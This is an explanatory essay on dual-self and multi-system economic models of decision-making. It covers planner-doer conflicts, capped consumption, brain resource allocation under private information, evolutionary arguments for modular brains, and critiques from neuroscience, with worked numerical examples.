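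An example shows how the planner can get round this. Suppose the woman can work up to eight hours on each date, and savings earn 10 per cent in between. A dinner out costs three hours' pay more than a meal at home. The doer would work six hours for the dinner half the time, and only two the other half. The planner counts the dinner as 3.3 hours of work, because that is how much later work the savings would have replaced. The planner therefore wants her to eat out only when the dinner is worth six hours' work to the doer.

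The planner can require eight hours' work on days when she eats out and six when she doesn't. Eating out now means two extra hours of work for the doer. The doer goes out when dinner is worth six. When dinner is worth two, it gains nothing by going, so suppose it stays at home. The planner would prefer eight hours' work on those days too, since each hour worked now saves 1.1 later. It therefore loses 0.2 hours each time she stays at home, or 0.1 on average. If she worked eight hours every day, the average loss would be 0.65 if she always ate out and 1.35 if she never did.

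Brocas and Carrillo (2006) summarise the rule as "work more today if you want to consume more today". The planner can learn how much the doer wants to consume only by requiring a sacrifice in return. Work is the only other thing this doer cares about, so the planner uses it as the owners of a firm use money.

### How impatience can arise

When the woman in this example stays at home, she turns down two extra hours' work that would save her 2.2 hours later. The planner lets her skip the two hours so that the doer has a reason to refuse dinners it doesn't much want. An observer might conclude that she discounts the future by more than 10 per cent between the two dates, even though the planner doesn't discount it at all.

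According to an article on VoxEU, Brocas and Carrillo's 2008 model also produces impatience that declines with delay, and different discount rates for different activities. A simpler calculation shows why impatience would decline when the parts look different distances ahead. Suppose the woman's choices give equal weight to a doer that counts only today and a planner that counts every day the same. A reward today has its full value because both count it, while a reward on any later day has half its value because only the planner counts it. She would take £50 today over £90 tomorrow, because the £90 is worth only £45 to her now. If both were a week further off, they would be worth £25 and £45, and she would wait for the £90.

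This calculation assumes that the two parts share power equally. In Brocas and Carrillo's model, the planner is in charge but makes concessions because it lacks information. The calculation also predicts a single drop in value after today, whereas Ainslie's hyperbola keeps falling. Choices between rewards at several long delays could distinguish between the two predictions.

### When a cap works better

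In Brocas and Carrillo's variant with the first and third conflicts, the doer looks as far ahead as the planner but is too excited by what is available now. The planner's best policy is to cap consumption and otherwise leave the doer alone. The 2006 summary of this rule is "consume what you want, just don't abuse".

Suppose the right amount to spend on an evening is equally likely to be any amount from £0 to £100, but the doer always wants to spend £20 too much. With no rule, the woman overspends by £20 every time. With a cap of £80, she still overspends by £20 when the right amount is below £60, but when it is between £60 and £100 she spends £80, which is correct on average. If harm is measured as the square of the error in pounds, it averages 400 with no rule, 293 with the cap and 833 with a fixed budget of £50. A lower cap would prevent more overspending but would also make her spend too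 little on more evenings.

So a person whose problem is short-sightedness should tie treats to work, while a person whose problem is excitement should set a limit. A model that included only "weak will" would not capture this useful distinction.

The model has weaker support from neuroscience. In early slides, Brocas and Carrillo list conflict between systems and limited access to information as assumptions based on evidence, but admit that there was no evidence yet for placing the planner above the doer or for giving the doer the private information. Their evidence for the conflict was the 2004 imaging study by McClure and colleagues, and later results have weakened that study's two-system interpretation.

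### Sharing limited resources

*Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2014) models what happens when someone does several things at once. A coordinator divides a fixed supply of resources between brain systems, each of which has the sole goal of doing its own task well. The systems don't differ in how far ahead they look.

Let k be the total supply, θᵢ the amount that system i needs and xᵢ the amount it gets. The system's performance is

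−(xᵢ − θᵢ)²/βᵢ

which is zero when it gets exactly what it needs and falls faster and faster as the shortage grows. A higher βᵢ means that shortages in that task matter less. The coordinator wants the highest total performance. It knows what system 0, which handles a simple movement, needs, but not what systems 1 and 2 need for their harder mental tasks.

Suppose a man is walking while he listens to directions and reads a sign. Walking perfectly would take all 20 units of the supply, but a shortage in walking matters only a quarter as much as one in listening or reading (β₀ = 4, β₁ = β₂ = 1). Listening and reading may each need anything from 0 to 12 units, with every amount equally likely.

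If the coordinator knew that listening needed 3 units and reading 12, it would face a total demand of 35 and a shortage of 15. It would take 10 from walking and 2.5 each from listening and reading, leaving listening with 0.5. But the listening system could avoid this by claiming to need 6. The apparent shortage would rise to 18, and the coordinator would take 3 from listening, leaving it with the 3 units it needed.

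Alonso and colleagues look for a scheme in which no system can gain by exaggerating its needs, whatever the others do, and in which no change would be better for both the coordinator and all the systems once those needs are known. The best such scheme gives each system what it requests, up to a cap that depends on the other system's request but not on its own. Requesting more than it needs can then only bring a system resources it has no use for, so it does best to report its needs truthfully, as in a second-price auction.

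The coordinator chooses the caps by comparing marginal benefits. A system that hits its cap of y could need anything from y to 12, or (12 + y)/2 on average, so its expected shortage is (12 − y)/2. If the other system uses z units, walking is short by y + z, and each unit of that shortage matters a quarter as much. Setting the two equal gives

(12 − y)/2 = (y + z)/4, so y = 8 − z/3.

If both systems hit their caps, each gets 6, which is also the least that either can count on if it needs it.

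| Needs of listening and reading | Shares if the coordinator knows the needs | Shares if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 2 and 2, walking 16 | 3 and 3, walking 14 |
| 3 and 12 | 0.5 and 9.5, walking 10 | 3 and 7, walking 10 |
| 12 and 12 | 8 and 8, walking 4 | 6 and 6, walking 8 |

A coordinator that knew what each mental task needed would leave both equally short in every row, but one that doesn't know lets the man do the easy tasks perfectly and the hard ones badly. Alonso and colleagues treat this as their main prediction about multitasking, and cite experiments in which people doing two tasks did better on the easier one.

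This could work without the brain systems sending messages or having information about each other. The coordinator could supply the three systems at steady rates, in the proportions 8 to 6 to 6, and track which ones use up their supply. With needs of 3 and 12, listening's need would be met halfway through, and it would stop. The coordinator would then divide the remaining 10 units, giving 4 to reading and 6 to walking, which would produce the shares in the table.

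When all three tasks matter equally, the formulas in the paper imply that not knowing the systems' needs makes the total loss about 17 per cent higher than with full knowledge. Serving the systems in a fixed order of priority would make it 59 or 66 per cent higher, depending on the order.

The model also predicts that attention will be slow to shift. If listening is difficult for a while, the coordinator learns to expect high needs there. Suppose it comes to expect that listening could need up to 18 units. The amount each system can count on then rises from 6 to 10.5 for listening and falls from 6 to 4.5 for reading. If reading suddenly becomes the harder task, its supplies will at first arrive too slowly. Alonso and colleagues connect this with task-switching experiments, in which people are briefly slower and make more mistakes after a change, while the brain areas that were busy before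 stay active.

The same reasoning applies to whether one system or two should handle a pair of tasks. A combined system would have information about both tasks' needs and could divide its share of resources well between them, but the coordinator could get information only about the total need. Alonso and colleagues find that combining is better when the tasks matter little and separating when they matter a lot.

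### What the brain scans support

Several imaging studies cited by Alonso and colleagues found that parts of the lateral prefrontal cortex become more active when people do two tasks at once than when they do one, do them in turn, or see both but attend to only one. This fits the idea of a coordinator. Other studies found that two tasks done together activate less brain tissue than the total activated by each alone, which fits the idea of a limited supply. Reaction times and error rates also rise during double tasks. But one of the studies found no extra prefrontal activity during double tasks. Alonso and colleagues suggest that its single tasks were already hard enough to activate the region, which is possible, but they offer this explanation after the fact.

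It is less clear what the limited resource is. An earlier version, Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo (2011), identified it as oxygen and glucose. The brain uses 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest, and 47 per cent of that goes on sending electrical signals along neurons. These figures show that thinking takes a lot of energy, but not that the listening system runs short because the reading system is using too much. The later version refers instead to "processing resources", which may include the strength of connections between neurons. The mathematics is the same either way, so accurate predictions of behaviour wouldn't show which resource is scarce.

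These studies also came before the model. They show that it fits some known results, which is weaker support than correctly predicting new ones.

### Whether evolution would produce a divided brain

Bisin and Iantchev (2010), in *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures*, ask why evolution would produce a brain with competing parts. They compare two designs with three modules each. In the unitary design, every module connects to every other, so a harmful mutation in any of them affects what the animal does. In the modular design, two adviser modules each recommend an action, and the third picks the one closer to its own standard.

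Some faults in the modular design may not affect behaviour, because if one adviser goes wrong, the third module can follow the other. If the three modules have collected two, one and one harmful mutations, all four affect behaviour in the unitary design, but at most two do in the modular one. Bisin and Iantchev prove that in a stable environment the modular population grows faster in the long run, even if its brains use as much energy as unitary ones. The advisers often disagree, but this rarely changes what the animals do.

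In a changing environment, the unitary design may respond more precisely, but the modular design still does better if its own precision is above a critical level. Disagreement is also useful, because some animals will act on advice that is wrong for present conditions but right if conditions change unnoticed.

Bisin and Iantchev see this as support for models such as the planner and the doer, but it supports them only indirectly. Much of the advantage comes from assuming that faults spread through one design and not the other, and from having a spare adviser. A car with two brake circuits is safer for the same reasons, though neither circuit has goals. The result makes a brain with separate parts more plausible, but it doesn't require one part to be patient and another impatient.

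### The objection from brain mechanisms

Herrmann-Pillath (2019), in *From dual systems to dual function*, argues that dual-system models don't explain behaviour in the way neuroscience requires. A mechanistic explanation has to specify what exactly happens, where the mechanism begins and ends, what its parts are, how they are organised, and when the process starts and stops. He thinks dual-system models fall short on all five.

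Dual-system models usually define the behaviour they want to explain as a departure from rational choice, which groups different kinds of behaviour together. Drinking a beer at home and drinking one in a pub may look like the same lapse, but the second may be mainly about being with friends. The models also tend to place reflection in the frontal cortex and impulse deeper in the brain, although many decisions involve both. A person can reconsider an impulse while the movement is still building up, so reflection isn't always the slower process.

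Herrmann-Pillath would keep the distinction between fast and slow but apply it to functions instead of systems. For example, an animal needs to escape predators quickly, and several mechanisms, some of them reflective, might help it do so.

Some economists reply that a theory of choice needs only to predict choices. Herrmann-Pillath grants that a policy such as changing the default pension plan can work even if nobody knows the mechanism. But designing a drug for addiction requires knowing what the drug should act on.

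The reply works well for Thaler and Shefrin, who say only that people behave as if they had two sets of preferences, but less well for Brocas and Carrillo, who justify their assumptions by citing brain research. If only the predictions matter, that research no longer supports the model, and the model has to predict behaviour better than simpler ones do. Brocas and Carrillo (2014), in *Dual-process theories of decision-making*, argue that models with several systems do fit behaviour better and make testable predictions. Judging that claim requires comparing these models with a model of a single agent whose preferences are allowed to be a little odd.

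### What a single agent would do just as well

For most of these predictions, it isn't hard to describe such an agent.

| Prediction | A single agent who would do the same |
|---|---|
| She pays to limit her own options | One who expects her preferences to reverse, or who dislikes being tempted |
| She works more on days when she spends more | One who enjoys treats more after hard work |
| Her impatience declines with delay | One who discounts hyperbolically |
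| She spends freely up to a limit | One who hates going over a round number |
| She does easy tasks perfectly and hard ones badly | One who can't tell in advance how hard a task is, and works on each until it is done or time runs out |
| Her attention lingers on a task that used to be hard | One who learns from experience what to expect |

Each of these agents needs its own peculiarity, while Brocas and Carrillo derive both declining impatience and the link between work and spending from the same conflict. This gives their model some support, but a few peculiarities may still be simpler than two agents and a rule. Changing what the planner or the coordinator knows would be a better way to tell the explanations apart.

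The planner already knows that dinner is worth a lot on the woman's birthday and little when she has a bad cold. It doesn't need to test the doer on either day, so she should work eight hours on both, although she eats out only on her birthday. A single agent who enjoys dinner more after hard work would still work longer on the birthday.

In a similar test for multitasking, an experimenter could tell people how hard each task will be and check that they understood. A single agent that had been dividing its effort without knowing this should now spread the shortage across both tasks. If people could say exactly how hard the tasks were but still did the easy one perfectly and the hard one badly, the information would seem not to reach whatever divides the effort.
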